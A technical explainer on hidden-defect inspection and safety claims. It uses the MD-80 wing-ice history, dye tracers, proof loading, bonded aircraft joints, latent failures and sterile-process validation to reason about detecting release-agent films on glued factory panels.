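Sometimes a product contains its own indicator. The Comirnaty COVID-19 vaccine contains sucrose, and heat raises the level of glucose in it. *Ensuring vaccine cold chain integrity* uses a reagent that produces colour when it reacts with glucose. The difference between samples that had been at 37 or 45°C and those that had stayed at 2 to 8°C was visible to the eye. The test needs a sample of the vaccine, so it is better suited to checking a few vials from a doubtful batch than every vial in a clinic. The published comparison used only three measurements at each temperature.

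### Clear ice on the MD-80

The most instructive history of an indicator comes from the MD-80, an airliner with two engines mounted behind the wings. After a long flight at high altitude, the fuel in the wings is so cold that moisture can freeze on top of them even when the air is well above freezing. The ice is clear, and it can break off and enter the engines when the wings flex at take-off. *Aircraft Ground Icing* (2006), from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, says it is nearly impossible to tell a wet wing from one with a thin film of ice by looking, and recommends touch as the only sure check. The de-icing experiment in Montreal supports this conclusion.

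At Finnair, Captain Jorma Eloranta tried several cheap aids. He used a small tab with coloured bands, which look distorted through clear ice, and triangles painted on the wing for a similar purpose. He also attached tufts of parachute cord, which cannot move if ice has buried them. But he warned that ice sometimes traps only the base of a tuft and leaves the rest free to move. A photograph in the Flight Safety Foundation article shows this under a layer of snow.

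McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-80, recommended triangles with tufts in 1986, and Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) fitted them in 1987. One of its aircraft flew from Zurich to Stockholm on 26 December 1991 and stood outside overnight with about 2,550 kg of cold fuel in each wing. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) describes the accident the next day.

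At about two in the morning, a technician noticed ice on the wings. No instruction required him to tell the mechanic who would check the aircraft before departure. At about 7.30, that mechanic saw frost under the wings, so he climbed a ladder, put one knee on the left wing and felt the front of it. He found slush but no ice, because the ice was further back, out of his reach. A crew then sprayed the aircraft with 850 litres of hot fluid. Nobody felt the wings afterwards, because the mechanic had found no ice earlier.

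The man with the spray nozzle saw one of the wing's four tufts move, while a passenger at a window saw tufts that did not. Both may have been right, because they may have been looking at different tufts, or the spray may have moved the free end of a tuft whose base was frozen. Either way, watching was the wrong test, because the instructions required someone to touch the tufts, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*.

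As the aircraft took off, three passengers saw ice come off the wings. The right engine began to surge 25 seconds later, and an automatic system that SAS did not know about increased the thrust, which made the surging worse. Within 78 seconds of lifting its nose, the aircraft had lost both engines. The pilots crash-landed in a field, where the fuselage broke into three pieces, and all 129 people on board survived. Another SAS aircraft, de-iced by the same crew, took off 18 minutes after the first. When it landed in Oslo, clear ice still covered about 20 per cent of one wing and 30 per cent of the other.

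The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation blamed SAS's instructions and routines for failing to ensure that the ice was removed. The wing had tufts, but the routine did not make anyone use them properly.

### Three directives in ten years

In January 1992, the FAA responded by giving operators 30 days to install the tufts and decals, which the SAS aircraft already had. More importantly, it added a rule that flight crews could not take off in cold, damp conditions, with frost under a wing, or after any de-icing until someone had checked the wings by eye and by hand. On aircraft with tufts, checking that they all moved freely could count as the physical check, so Eloranta's frozen bases were still a weakness.

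Ice kept getting into engines. In the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model DC-9-80 Series Airplanes and Model MD-88 Airplanes* (2001), the agency concluded that the visual and physical checks "may not be adequate" to keep the fleet safe. It gave operators three years to install either an electric heater on the wing or an ice detector. The difference in cost helps to explain why the tufts came first:

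| Measure | Estimated cost per aircraft |
|---|---|
| Tufts and decals | $205 |
| Ice detector | $47,400–87,400 |
| Wing heater | $88,000–151,000 |

Several commenters wanted a deadline of 18 months or two years, arguing that hands-on checks were too weak to rely on for longer. The FAA kept three years so that operators could fit the heaters during scheduled heavy maintenance. Others pointed out weaknesses in both replacements. Most detectors sense ice at one point and could miss it elsewhere on the wing. Heaters left on during a snowstorm had melted snow, which ran into the flaps and spoilers and refroze. De-icing crews overlooked this ice, and some of it had apparently reached an engine. The FAA answered that the detectors on related aircraft had caused no reported unsafe condition, and that the heaters were approved to prevent ice, not to melt snow.

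The agency already knew that heaters could produce electrical arcs. For some makes, it required a protective device and, until one was fitted, electrical tests at least every 150 days. It accepted a heater from AlliedSignal (later Honeywell) without requiring a separate device, but then received reports of short circuits in that heater. Investigators found a hole burned through the cover of a connection unit in one case and a small pit in the skin of the wing in another (FAA, 2002). Chafed wires appeared to be the cause, and prolonged arcing could have damaged the wing's structure.

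The FAA gave operators 72 hours to disable the Honeywell heaters. They had to go back to checking the wings by hand and reinstall any missing tufts within 30 days. The original deadline for a working heater or detector still applied. The agency called the order an interim action because Honeywell was developing a repair. The FAA (2003) later corrected some references in the directive but left the order in force.

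The tufts served as a stopgap for about a decade, then as the fallback when their replacement failed. They were quick and cheap to install, but they depended on someone reaching them and testing them correctly. The heater removed that dependence by preventing the ice, but it put high-energy wiring on the wing, which could burn a hole in it. None of the directives gives the number of take-offs with undetected ice before and after each change, so the history does not show how much risk each measure removed.

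If the panel factory introduces a tracer, it should keep the water-break equipment and the workers who know how to use it. The 2001 directive let operators remove their tufts once they had a heater, and some may have had to put the tufts back a year later.

### How indicators fail

An indicator can fail before the camera takes a picture, in the picture, or in the model, and it can do harm even when it works perfectly.

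| Failure | Example | How the factory can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator does not change | Ice freezes only the base of a tuft | Use the thinnest film that matters and the lowest permitted dose of dye |
| The indicator ages | Dye fades in storage | Use release agent at the end of its shelf life |
| Something masks the indicator | Snow covers a tuft | Photograph panels in the most humid air allowed, and with some dust on them |
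| The camera cannot separate the colours | The panel glows in a similar colour | Test every panel colour with the production lamp and filter |
| The model ignores the change | Its training images contain no glowing films | Test the software version that will run on the line |
| The indicator harms the material | Dye weakens the glue | Glue panels made with and without the dye, then pull them apart |

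A model trained to detect dull patches won't necessarily reject a bright green one, and this failure is easy to overlook because a glowing film is so obvious to a person. The engineers can retrain the model, or they can add a simple rule that rejects any panel with more than a set number of bright pixels in the ultraviolet image. Such a rule is much easier to verify than a neural network, and it may be all they need if the tracer works well.

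Ageing and missing dye are the most dangerous failures, because they affect every panel at once. If one drum of release agent arrives without dye, inspection will miss all the masked films from that drum, and the records will show fewer defects than usual. A worker should check a drop from each drum under the lamp before anyone uses the drum.

### What a tracer is worth to the factory

On the factory's earlier figures, 20 masked films and 9.8 visible ones escape per million panels. Let t be the share of masked films that the tracer reveals. The masked fraction falls from m to m(1 − t), and the escape rate becomes

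p[m(1 − t) + (1 − m(1 − t))(1 − d)].

If the tracer reveals 90 per cent of the 20 masked films, 18 become visible and two stay hidden. A model trained on glowing films misses 1 per cent of the 18, or 0.18. Adding the two hidden films and the 9.8 already visible films that the model misses gives about 12.0 escapes per million. The calculation assumes that the tracer does not make those 9.8 films easier to see.

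The result depends heavily on the model:

| Tracer and model | Otherwise masked films that escape, per million panels | Visible films missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracer, d = 99% | 20.0 | 9.8 | 29.8 |
| Tracer, but the model flags only 60% of glowing films | 9.2 | 9.8 | 19.0 |
| Tracer, with a model trained on glowing films, d = 99% | 2.2 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Tracer, d = 99.9% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

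Buying the better model cuts escapes by three-quarters with the tracer, compared with less than a third without it, because most of the escapes that remain after adding the tracer are films that a model can detect. On humid days, when a fifth of the films are masked, the tracer alone lowers the escape rate from 208 to about 30 per million.

The tracer also makes the total number of escaped panels less sensitive to the masked fraction, which the engineers know only roughly. If 5 per cent of all films are masked, the top of their range, about 60 panels per million would escape without a tracer and 15 with one. Even a poor tracer that revealed a fifth of the masked films would bring that worst case just below the factory's limit of 50.

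The tracer also provides evidence about masking in real production. The camera can photograph every panel in ordinary light and again under the ultraviolet lamp. Whenever a panel glows, the engineers can check whether the model would have passed it on the ordinary image alone. They should expect only four to six such panels a year, too few for a precise estimate of m, but fifteen in the first year would be strong evidence that they had underestimated the number of escapes. The count will always omit films that the tracer fails to reveal.

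### Testing the indicator and the model together

The system catches a film only if the film glows, the camera records the glow, and the model rejects the panel. The supplier may show that the dye glows, and the software team may show that the model recognises glowing films, but neither result gives the detection probability on the line. If 98 per cent of the films glow, the camera records 97 per cent of those, and the model rejects the panel in 95 per cent of the recorded cases, the system catches only about 90 per cent of the films.

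The engineers should first test whether the tracer weakens the bond, because a tracer that does is useless even if it glows brightly. Suppose the strength of individual bonds varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average. If the tracer does no harm, pull-testing 50 bonds made with it and 50 made without it gives about an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average loss of strength is below 5 per cent. The tracer might also attack the glue slowly, so some of the bonds should spend time in heat and damp before the test.

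For the detection test, the engineers coat panels with films of the thickness the safety claim covers. They use the oldest release agent and the weakest dose of dye the factory would accept, and they work in humid air. As in the water-break trial, they photograph each panel in ordinary light first and keep the ones the model passes. Then they switch on the ultraviolet lamp and run the complete system exactly as in production. They should spread the work over several days and several drums of release agent, so that one good batch does not decide the result.

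If the tracer and model together miss no more than 13 of the films on 100 such panels, the engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the combination detects at least 80 per cent of similar films. They would have to coat about 500 panels to get these 100, since only a fifth of the films are masked. A system with a true detection rate of 89 per cent, as in the example, would pass this test about 80 per cent of the time. The safety case should then use the 80 per cent that the test supports, because the assessor can check that figure. This raises the estimate slightly, from 12.0 to 13.8 escapes per million.

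The engineers also measure each panel's glow with a laboratory instrument and save the camera's images, so that they can find the reason if the system misses a film. If the film doesn't glow, the dye failed. If it glows but the image doesn't show it, the lamp, filter or camera needs work. If the glow is clear in the image, the model needs work.

Clean panels, including some that have touched dyed moulds or a worker's gloves, need their own trial. If none of 149 clean panels triggers a rejection, the tracer's false-alarm rate is below 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A high rate would suggest that the dye is spreading without the release agent.

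Passing the trial once is weak evidence that the lamp will still work next month. The factory should keep a few reference panels with a thin dyed film that the model cannot detect in ordinary light, and send one through the station at the start and end of every shift. It should replace these panels regularly, because their dye will fade as well. If the system passes a reference panel, the supervisor stops the line and holds every panel made since the last correct rejection until workers have given it a water-break test.

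## Requiring later checks and designing for a missed defect

The camera, the water-break test and the tracer all have to catch a film before gluing. In case they miss one, the factory can also test the glued panels before shipping them, or design the product so that a weak bond does no harm. Aircraft manufacturers have decades of experience with both approaches, because they can't routinely measure the strength of a glued joint either.

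### When a later check counts

A mandatory downstream check is a later test that every item must pass before it can cause harm, whatever the result of the earlier inspection. It must detect the masked defect or the weakness that defect causes. An ultrasonic scan for gaps in the glue would not count, because glue can touch a contaminated surface without gaps and still not grip it. A yearly maintenance visit would not count either if a panel might fall in its first month.

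The check must cover every panel, including those the camera passed. A panel with a masked film looks like a clean one, so it gets the same range of contamination scores. If the factory exempts the 90 per cent of panels with the lowest scores, it also exempts about 18 of the 20 masked films per million. The requirement to check panels the camera passed is the easiest to lose, because such an exemption looks like a sensible way to save time. People make the same mistake without software, as when nobody repeated the hands-on ice check on the MD-80 because a mechanic had found no ice earlier.

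A written instruction is a weak way to enforce the check. It is better to have the packing machine reject any serial number without a recorded pass.

### What the common checks can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Damage or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof load | A joint weaker than the applied load | A joint that weakens later | Can start cracks in sound joints |
| Pressure test | A vessel too weak for the test pressure | Damage that grows in service | The vessel may burst, and workers may have to drain and dry it |
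| Leak test | A path through a seal or joint | A weak joint that is still tight | Little damage, but small leaks take time to show |
| Functional test | A product that fails when someone operates it | Weakness that normal operation does not expose | Wear, and time on the test stand |
| Hold point | A missing record or a failed result | Anything the records omit | Stock waits for someone to release it |

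A hold point is a stage where work stops until a named person allows it to continue. It can keep the factory from shipping panels before the test results arrive, but it cannot detect a film. Leak and functional tests would do little to find weak bonds in the glued panels, because a weak bond can be airtight and can hold while someone opens and closes the product.

That leaves the proof load, in which a machine pulls on each glued pair with slightly more than the highest force expected in service. Suppose that a sound bond can carry five times that service force and the factory tests at 1.2 times. TWI put the loss of strength in a kissing bond at 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave between 0.5 and 1.0 times the service force, so the bond would break in the test. A bond that lost only 70 per cent of its strength to a film could still carry 1.5 times the service force and would pass. If damp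 then removed 40 per cent of the remaining strength, the bond would hold only 0.9 times the service force and could fail in use.

A stronger pull would catch more of these bonds, but it could also damage sound ones. To check for damage, the engineers can proof-load one batch, leave another unloaded, age both in heat and damp, and then pull all the pairs apart. They could also keep every pair in warm, damp air for a few days before the proof load, so that some of the vulnerable bonds weaken first. At 400 pairs a day, a five-day wait would keep 2,000 pairs in storage, and testing each pair for two minutes would take about 13 hours of work a day.

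### The three routes for glued aircraft joints

An aircraft's limit load is the highest load its designers expect in service. An intact structure must withstand the ultimate load, which is normally 1.5 times as high, and a structure with a large hidden defect must still carry at least the limit load.

The FAA's advisory circular *Composite Aircraft Structure* (AC 20-107B, 2009) describes one acceptable way to meet the rules. For glued joints whose failure would destroy the aircraft, it quotes a rule for small aeroplanes that the agency normally expected airliners and helicopters to meet too. The rule requires the manufacturer to show, in one of three ways, that each such joint can carry limit load.

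One way to design for a missed defect is to limit how far a glued joint can separate. Engineers calculate the largest disbond, or separated area, at which the structure can still carry limit load, then add features that prevent a larger one. For example, a stiffening rib glued along the inside of a wing skin can also be bolted to it at regular intervals. If the glue fails between two rows of bolts, the bolts should stop the separation from spreading, and the rest of the structure carries the load.

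The manufacturer can instead proof-test every aircraft it builds by applying the critical limit load to each critical joint. The only other option is to establish a repeatable and reliable non-destructive inspection that ensures the strength of each joint.

In practice, manufacturers use bolts and rivets. CompositesWorld's *Certification of bonded composite primary structures*, from around 2014, cites a Boeing paper which found that proof-testing every critical joint on every new aircraft would be prohibitively expensive, and that no inspection method could measure a bond's long-term strength. Thomas Kruse, a bonding researcher at Airbus, told the magazine that a rivet gives the load a second path, so the joint can carry limit load even if all the glue fails.

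The fasteners themselves are cheap. *Recommendation Report to FAA Structural Bonding* (Fualdes, Davis and Chesmar, 2021) estimates that a conventional composite fuselage needs about 1,000 of them, mostly around doors and access holes, and that drilling and installing them costs about $2,900. That estimate excludes their effect on the design. Every hole concentrates stress, and CompositesWorld reports that parts without holes could be thinner and lighter. Kruse also warned that the usual fasteners do not always stop a crack.

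The FAA lists a weakness in each route. A proof test may pass a bond that loses its strength only after time and exposure. As of 2009, nobody had reliably demonstrated an inspection for weak bonds at production scale. Fasteners protect against an occasional local fault, such as a patch of contamination, but are not meant to make up for a bad bonding process across a whole fleet.

This is because the calculation normally allows for only one failed section of glue at a time. Fualdes and colleagues point out that many designs could not carry limit load if the glue failed in two neighbouring sections. If a wing has 100 glued sections in a row, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being weak, about one wing in a million will have two weak sections side by side. If poor surface preparation raises each section's chance to one in ten, about 60 per cent of wings will.

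All three routes therefore also require a well-controlled bonding process. The FAA treats adhesion failure, in which the glue comes away from the surface, as unacceptable in any kind of test. If it appears in production, the manufacturer must immediately find the cause and isolate all the affected parts. The panel factory should do the same when a pair separates under the proof load, because other panels from that mould may have passed with bonds that will weaken later.

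### What the industry concluded twelve years later

Fualdes, Davis and Chesmar wrote for a working group of manufacturers, airlines and the FAA. The FAA had asked the group how to deal with weak bonds. By then, more general requirements had replaced the small-aeroplane rule, but the industry had adopted the rule's three routes as good practice. The working group recommended no change to the rules for airliners. It wanted clearer guidance, with process control as the main protection and a design that survives a failed bond as the second.

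The 2009 circular warned that proof tests "may not detect" weak bonds, but the group proposed stating that the tests have been shown not to detect them reliably. It also found that no practical inspection, in a factory or in service, could do so. The group strongly discouraged relying on glue in metal structures with only one load path, and noted that helicopter rotor blades of this kind had suffered several fatal bond failures. The FAA had already limited the size of glued repairs to critical structure in 2014. The structure must still be able to carry limit load if the entire repair fails.

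The members disagreed about what should happen after a bond fails between two rows of fasteners. The aircraft can still carry limit load but may no longer withstand ultimate load, and without a scheduled inspection it could fly in that condition for years. Most members wanted manufacturers to set inspection intervals for such damage. Two objected to the recurring cost of looking for a failure that no specific threat was known to cause.

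With an ultrasonic roller, an inspector needs about 15 minutes for each metre of glued stiffener, so one wing skin with 240 metres takes around 60 hours. The group also considered a careful visual inspection, which can sometimes find a crack at the edge of the glue, but judged a general visual inspection inadequate. Despite the time required, the majority has the better argument, because the fasteners were there to make one failure survivable, and if nobody finds that failure, the aircraft may not survive the next one.

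### Breaking weak bonds with a laser

Laser bond inspection might eventually provide the reliable test that the aviation rules allow for. It is a version of the laser shock test that Malinowski and colleagues tried. CompositesWorld's *Laser bondline inspection becomes reality*, from about 2022, describes the version that Boeing, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the laser company LSP Technologies had developed over two decades.

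The method is a very small proof test, repeated at many points. An operator covers the surface with a sacrificial layer such as black tape, and the machine runs water over it. A laser pulse vaporises some of the tape in a spot 8 to 10 mm wide. The water confines the expanding plasma, which drives a compression wave into the part. The wave reflects from the far side as a tension wave and pulls on the glue as it returns. If the bond is weak, it breaks, and a conventional scan can then find the gap by comparison with a scan made before the pulse.

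Boeing and the laboratory had run more than 14,000 tests, including some on imitation wing skins with glued stiffeners. They report finding every weak bond in the demonstration structure, including six whose condition the testers did not know beforehand. Some parts that had passed conventional inspection were much weaker than expected. The results are encouraging, but they come from the people developing the method. Even if all six of those tests were independent, six successes out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61 per cent.

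The pulse needs separate calibration for each combination of glue, material, thickness and shape. A pulse that is too strong breaks sound bonds, and one that is too weak leaves bad ones intact. The developers had not fully evaluated metal-to-metal joints, and the method can't inspect the bond between a honeycomb core and its skin. Their prototype was a cart four metres long, usually moved by forklift, with an inspection head too bulky to fit in some places.

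The test could also miss a small contaminated patch between test points. In the earlier CompositesWorld article, LSP's David Lahrman gave the example of one test point per square inch. At that spacing, spots 10 mm wide cover only 12 per cent of the glued area. As with any proof load, a bond could also pass the test and weaken later.

The developers thought the method was ready for production use, and the Air Force was considering it. LSP expected a more capable machine by mid-2025. But Marc Piehl, who led the work at Boeing, said that features to stop damage from spreading would still be necessary. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Air Force collaboration could increase use of composites in aerospace manufacturing* presents the laser as an addition to process control. Before giving the method credit in a safety case, an assessor should ask for results from a production line and evidence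 that a certification authority has accepted them for a comparable joint. Such evidence would give the panel factory a good reason to review its finding that no practical instrument can measure the bond.

### A backup that may already have failed

The factory could apply the fastener idea by fitting steel catches behind each panel, strong enough to hold it without glue. If a weak bond gave way, the panel would then hang loose instead of falling. The catches should also leave a visible gap or a rattle when the glue fails, so that someone repairs the panel.

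But a catch can break without anyone noticing, because the glue is carrying the load. Suppose catches fail at a rate λ, and someone tests them at intervals of T and repairs every fault found. The chance that a catch has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next one, so the average is about λT/2.

This assumes that the test finds every fault. A technician who pushes on a panel may notice a broken catch but not a corroded anchor that will give way under the full load. If the test finds only a share C of failures, the rest stay hidden for the catch's whole life, L. The average probability that the backup has already failed is then about

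CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.

For a failure rate of one in a million per hour, yearly tests, a 20-year life and a C of 90 per cent, the two parts are 0.0039 and 0.0088. The total is about 0.013, or roughly one catch in 79, and over two-thirds of it comes from the 10 per cent of failures that the test cannot find. Changing the test has very different effects depending on what the factory changes:

| Test and replacement | Average probability of failure |
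|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds 90% of failures | 0.0127 |
| Monthly test that finds 90% | 0.0091 |
| Yearly test that finds 90%, with new catches after 10 years | 0.0083 |
| Yearly test that finds 99% | 0.0052 |

Testing twelve times as often cuts the average probability by only 28 per cent, while finding most of the overlooked failures cuts it by 59 per cent. The probability rises with age, reaching about 0.025, twice the average, just before the end of the 20 years, and old bonds may be the most likely to fail.

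The two failures must be independent for the engineers to multiply this probability by the chance that the glue fails. Humid air could make them dependent by hiding a film in the factory and later corroding the steel catches that are supposed to hold the panel. Stainless steel would be a sensible choice for them.

### The aviation rule on hidden failures

Aviation regulators call a failure latent if it stays hidden from crews and maintenance staff. In 2024 the FAA amended 14 CFR 25.1309, the safety rule for equipment and systems on large aircraft, to address latent failures explicitly. A latent failure is significant if, together with other specific failures or events, it could cause a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. The manufacturer must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, or else minimise how long they can last. This requirement does not apply to systems that would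 still meet the rule's limits on such outcomes with the latent failure already present.

The rule is stricter where two failures can together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that adding redundancy is impractical and that the catastrophe is still "remote" once either hidden failure has occurred. In FAA practice, "remote" means a probability of no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. For each evident failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must also add up to no more than one in 1,000.

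This last limit stops a manufacturer from excusing an unreliable backup on the grounds that the main system rarely fails. The panel catches would not meet it. More frequent testing would not help, because the failures that the test cannot find contribute 0.0088 on their own. Even a test that found every failure would have to be run about every 12 weeks to keep the average probability at one in 1,000, and every six weeks to keep the probability from ever exceeding that level.

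The rule does not apply to factory panels or to glued aircraft structure, which has its own requirements. But an assessor can use the same reasoning, because a masked film is a latent failure from the moment the panel passes the camera inspection. If the catches are the only other protection, the assessor should ask how likely they are to have failed already.

### Validating a process when testing uses up the product

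Some manufacturers can neither test every finished item nor design the product to tolerate a defect. They rely on process validation, which means gathering evidence in advance that a process, run within stated limits, consistently produces acceptable items. Sterile medicines are the standard example. Testing an injection for microbes makes it unusable, because the laboratory opens the container and incubates the contents.

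Testing a small sample usually misses rare contamination. A standard sterility test takes 20 containers from a large batch. If one container in 1,000 is contaminated, the sample has a 2 per cent chance of including a contaminated one. If one in 100 is contaminated, the chance is 18 per cent.

For medicines that can withstand heat, the manufacturer sterilises the sealed containers with steam and calculates the result. Under constant conditions, heat kills the same fraction of the surviving microbes each minute. If D is the time needed to kill 90 per cent of them, the expected number of survivors N after time t is given by

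log₁₀ N = log₁₀ N₀ − t/D,

where N₀ is the starting number. With a million spores in a container and a D of 1.5 minutes, 18 minutes of heating leaves an expected 0.000001 survivors. That is about one non-sterile container in a million, the usual target. By the 3/n rule, confirming this figure through testing would take three million containers without a single contaminated one. Engineers instead put temperature probes and heat-resistant spores in the places that are hardest to heat, and repeat the cycle to show that it works there.

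Many medicines would not survive the heat of steam sterilisation, so workers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and put them together in a very clean room. To validate this process, they run the line with a liquid in which microbes can grow, incubate the filled containers and look for growth. The FDA's 2004 guidance on aseptic processing suggests starting with runs of 5,000 to 10,000 containers. A run of 5,000 with no growth shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the contamination rate is below about 600 per million. That limit is 600 times the target for steam sterilisation.

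Validation cannot catch a fault that was absent from the trials. A glove may tear during one production run, or trapped air may keep a few bottles cool in a steriliser whose main probe gives a normal reading. A supplier may change an ingredient in a way that routine measurements do not detect. Every record can then show a correct process even though some containers are contaminated.

The trials can also miss the same defects as the inspection. If the panel factory validated its cleaning process by photographing the cleaned panels, it would count every masked film as a success. It should instead glue panels at the limits of temperature, humidity and waiting time it plans to allow, and then break them. The FAA recommends also testing outside the permitted limits, to show that a small deviation will not ruin the bond. It warns that tests that slide the two parts past each other do not reliably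 reveal poor long-term adhesion, and that peeling them apart has proved better.

During production, the factory can check the surface before each gluing step. CompositesWorld describes instruments that measure the angle at which a water drop meets the surface. This is in effect a numerical version of the water-break test. In Boeing's proposed system, software would compare the angle with the permitted range and show the worker whether to continue or prepare the surface again.

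The factory can also glue small test strips alongside the panels, using the same glue and surface treatment, and peel them apart. In an aircraft example from Fualdes and colleagues, making and testing three such specimens for each of 600 aircraft a year costs about $2.2 million, or $1,200 per specimen. Strips for moulded panels should cost far less. The strips would reveal a bad batch of glue or a cleaning bath that had stopped working, but if one panel came out of its mould with a film on it, every strip from that shift could still be sound.

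## Choosing the remedies and writing the safety claim

The factory could change its moulds, dye the release agent, pull on every glued pair, run water over the panels or stop work in humid weather. It can't afford all of these, and some would add little to the others. The assessor will want to know why the engineers chose their remedies and what the factory can truthfully claim afterwards.

### An order of preference

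| Preference | Remedy | Example at the factory | What the benefit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard or tolerate the defect | Moulds that need no release agent, or steel catches behind each panel | A design that works as intended |
| 2 | Make the defect visible | Dye in the release agent | Dye in every drum and a model that rejects glowing films |
| 3 | Add a mandatory check | A proof load on every pair | Weak bonds that are already weak at the time of the test |
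| 4 | Add an independent inspection | A water-break test | Attentive people, and misses that differ from the camera's |
| 5 | Restrict the conditions of use | No gluing in humid air | Knowing every condition that hides films |
| 6 | Refuse the claim | No safety claim for panels glued in humid air | An assessor who can withstand pressure |

Removing the hazard or tolerating the defect ranks highest because it works even if the engineers have misjudged the masked fraction. At the top of the engineers' range, the camera alone lets through about 60 contaminated panels per million, or 12 a year. If all of those bonds fail and on average 1.3 per cent of the catches have already failed, one panel will fall about every six and a half years, assuming the two failures are independent. This estimate does not depend on what hid the film.

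A tracer comes next because it reveals the film before gluing, while a worker can still clean the panel. The proof load finds the problem later, when the factory has to scrap the pair, but it covers every pair and does not depend on an image. The water-break test ranks lower because it relies on people watching for something they almost never see. Restricting the conditions leaves the blind spot in place and requires a supervisor to stop work whenever the air is humid, even if an order is late.

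EU machinery law requires a similar order. Machine builders must first design out risks as far as possible, then add protective measures, and then warn users about any remaining risks.

The order changes if a remedy introduces a serious hazard, as the wing heaters on the MD-80 did. It also depends on how soon each remedy can be used. The factory can stop gluing panels photographed in humid air as soon as engineers confirm that humid air masks films, but the tracer and the proof load need months of trials. The factory should therefore start with the restriction on gluing, although it is the least durable remedy, and keep it until the better ones have passed their trials.

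Restricting photography to dry air would leave 10 escapes per million, compared with 12.0 for the tracer, if humid air is the only cause of masking. But the engineers only know that dry air is safe under the conditions they have tried, while a tracer can also reveal films hidden by something they never thought of. If the factory can afford a dryer for the camera station, it should install one as well as the tracer.

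If panels stick in moulds without release agent and the product has no room for catches, the factory chooses the tracer and the proof load. But if a falling panel could kill someone, the assessor should first ask whether the designers can make room for catches.

### Combining the tracer with the proof load

With the tracer in place, the camera passes about 12 contaminated panels per million. The tracer fails to reveal the film on two of them, and the model misses a visible film on the other 10. The factory then pulls on every glued pair. In a trial with ordinary films, this broke 95 per cent of the weak bonds.

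If the proof load is equally good at finding all 12, the number that remain is

12.0 × 0.05 = 0.6 per million.

If it misses both of the films that the tracer failed to reveal, the number is

2.0 + (10.0 × 0.05) = 2.5 per million.

At 200,000 panels a year, the first result means one contaminated panel about every eight years, and the second one every two years. The trial with ordinary films would give 95 per cent in both cases, so it cannot show which is right. The assessor has to test the assumption that the proof load catches films the tracer missed as often as it catches others.

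There is good reason to doubt it. The tracer probably misses the thinnest films, because they glow least. A very thin film may also do less initial damage to a new bond, which could then survive the proof load and weaken in service. But a film may stay dark because its dye has faded, and such a film could be thick enough for the proof load to detect easily.

The engineers can test the proof load on panels they already have from the tracer trial. If the tracer and model together detect 89 per cent of masked films, about 11 of the trial's 100 panels will have passed in both ordinary and ultraviolet light. The engineers can glue each of these to a clean panel, store the pairs in warm, damp air as they would in production, and apply the proof load. If all 11 bonds break, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the proof load catches at least 76 per cent of similar films.

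If a bond survives, the engineers should age it longer and then pull it apart. If it is still as strong as a clean bond, its film was harmless and they can leave it out of the count. Otherwise, it counts as a miss.

The safety case should also replace the best estimates with figures that the evidence supports. The engineers judge that at most 5 per cent of films are masked. Their trial supports a detection rate of 80 per cent for the tracer and model on those films. Suppose the camera misses no more than 12 of 1,000 visible films in a further trial, which supports a detection probability of at least 98 per cent.

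| Contaminated panels per million | Best estimates | Cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| Masked films that pass the camera and tracer | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Other films that the camera misses | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Remaining if the proof load catches 95% of both | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Remaining if it catches none of the masked films | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Remaining if it catches 76% of the masked films | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The cautious column is a worst case within the stated ranges, except that it still assumes one panel in 1,000 has a film. The factory could reasonably claim that at most 5 panels per million are contaminated, which leaves room for the defect rate to rise by half.

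The engineers should decide before the trial how many surviving bonds would defeat that claim. If one of the 11 survives, the cautious total rises to about 4.6 per million and the claim still holds. If two survive, it rises to about 5.7 and the claim fails.

### Three versions of the claim

The factory might first draft the claim as "The vision system prevents contaminated panels from reaching the gluing station." No test could support this claim, because the camera passes panels with masked films.

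A second draft limits the claim to dry air: "In air below 60 per cent relative humidity, the camera rejects at least 98 per cent of release-agent films above the stated thickness and at most 2 per cent of clean panels." Trials with prepared panels can support this claim, and dry days account for nine-tenths of production. But customers need to know about the panels, and the claim describes only the camera's performance. It also gives the factory no basis for gluing panels on humid days.

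The third draft is about the product and names each safeguard:

"Of the glued panels we ship, at most 5 per million have a release-agent film that makes the bond too weak. The claim covers the listed moulds, release agent and panel colours, up to the highest humidity in our trials. It depends on the following safeguards. A worker checks every drum of release agent for dye. The camera inspects every panel in ordinary and ultraviolet light. A reference panel tests the camera station at the start and end of each shift. Every pair spends five days in warm, damp air before a machine applies the proof load, and the packing machine rejects any pair without a recorded pass. The claim does not cover other contaminants or other causes of weak bonds."

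The factory can make this claim only after the 11-bond trial. Until then, the cautious figure is 11 per million, and the factory should keep the restriction on humid days.

### The argument behind the third version

Each part of the argument needs evidence and an owner, a person who has to act if that part stops being true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
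| At most 1.5 panels per 1,000 have a film | Laboratory analysis of rejected panels, with an allowance for masked films | The allowance is large enough | A worn mould leaves more release agent | Moulding manager |
| At most 5% of films are masked in ordinary light | Humid-air trials and humidity logs | Prepared films resemble natural ones | Something other than humidity hides films | Inspection engineer |
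| The tracer and camera detect at least 80% of masked films | 100 panels, with at most 13 misses | Every drum contains enough dye | A drum arrives without dye | Stores manager |
| The camera detects at least 98% of visible films | 1,000 panels, with at most 12 misses | The line uses the tested camera and model | A software update changes the model | Software engineer |
| The proof load catches at least 95% of ordinary films and 76% of those the tracer misses | 59 and 11 bonds, with no survivors | Damp storage brings out the weakness | Some bonds weaken only after shipping | Test engineer |
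| No pair can skip the proof load | Attempts to pack untested pairs | Each pair has a unique serial number | Someone overrides the packing machine | Dispatch manager |

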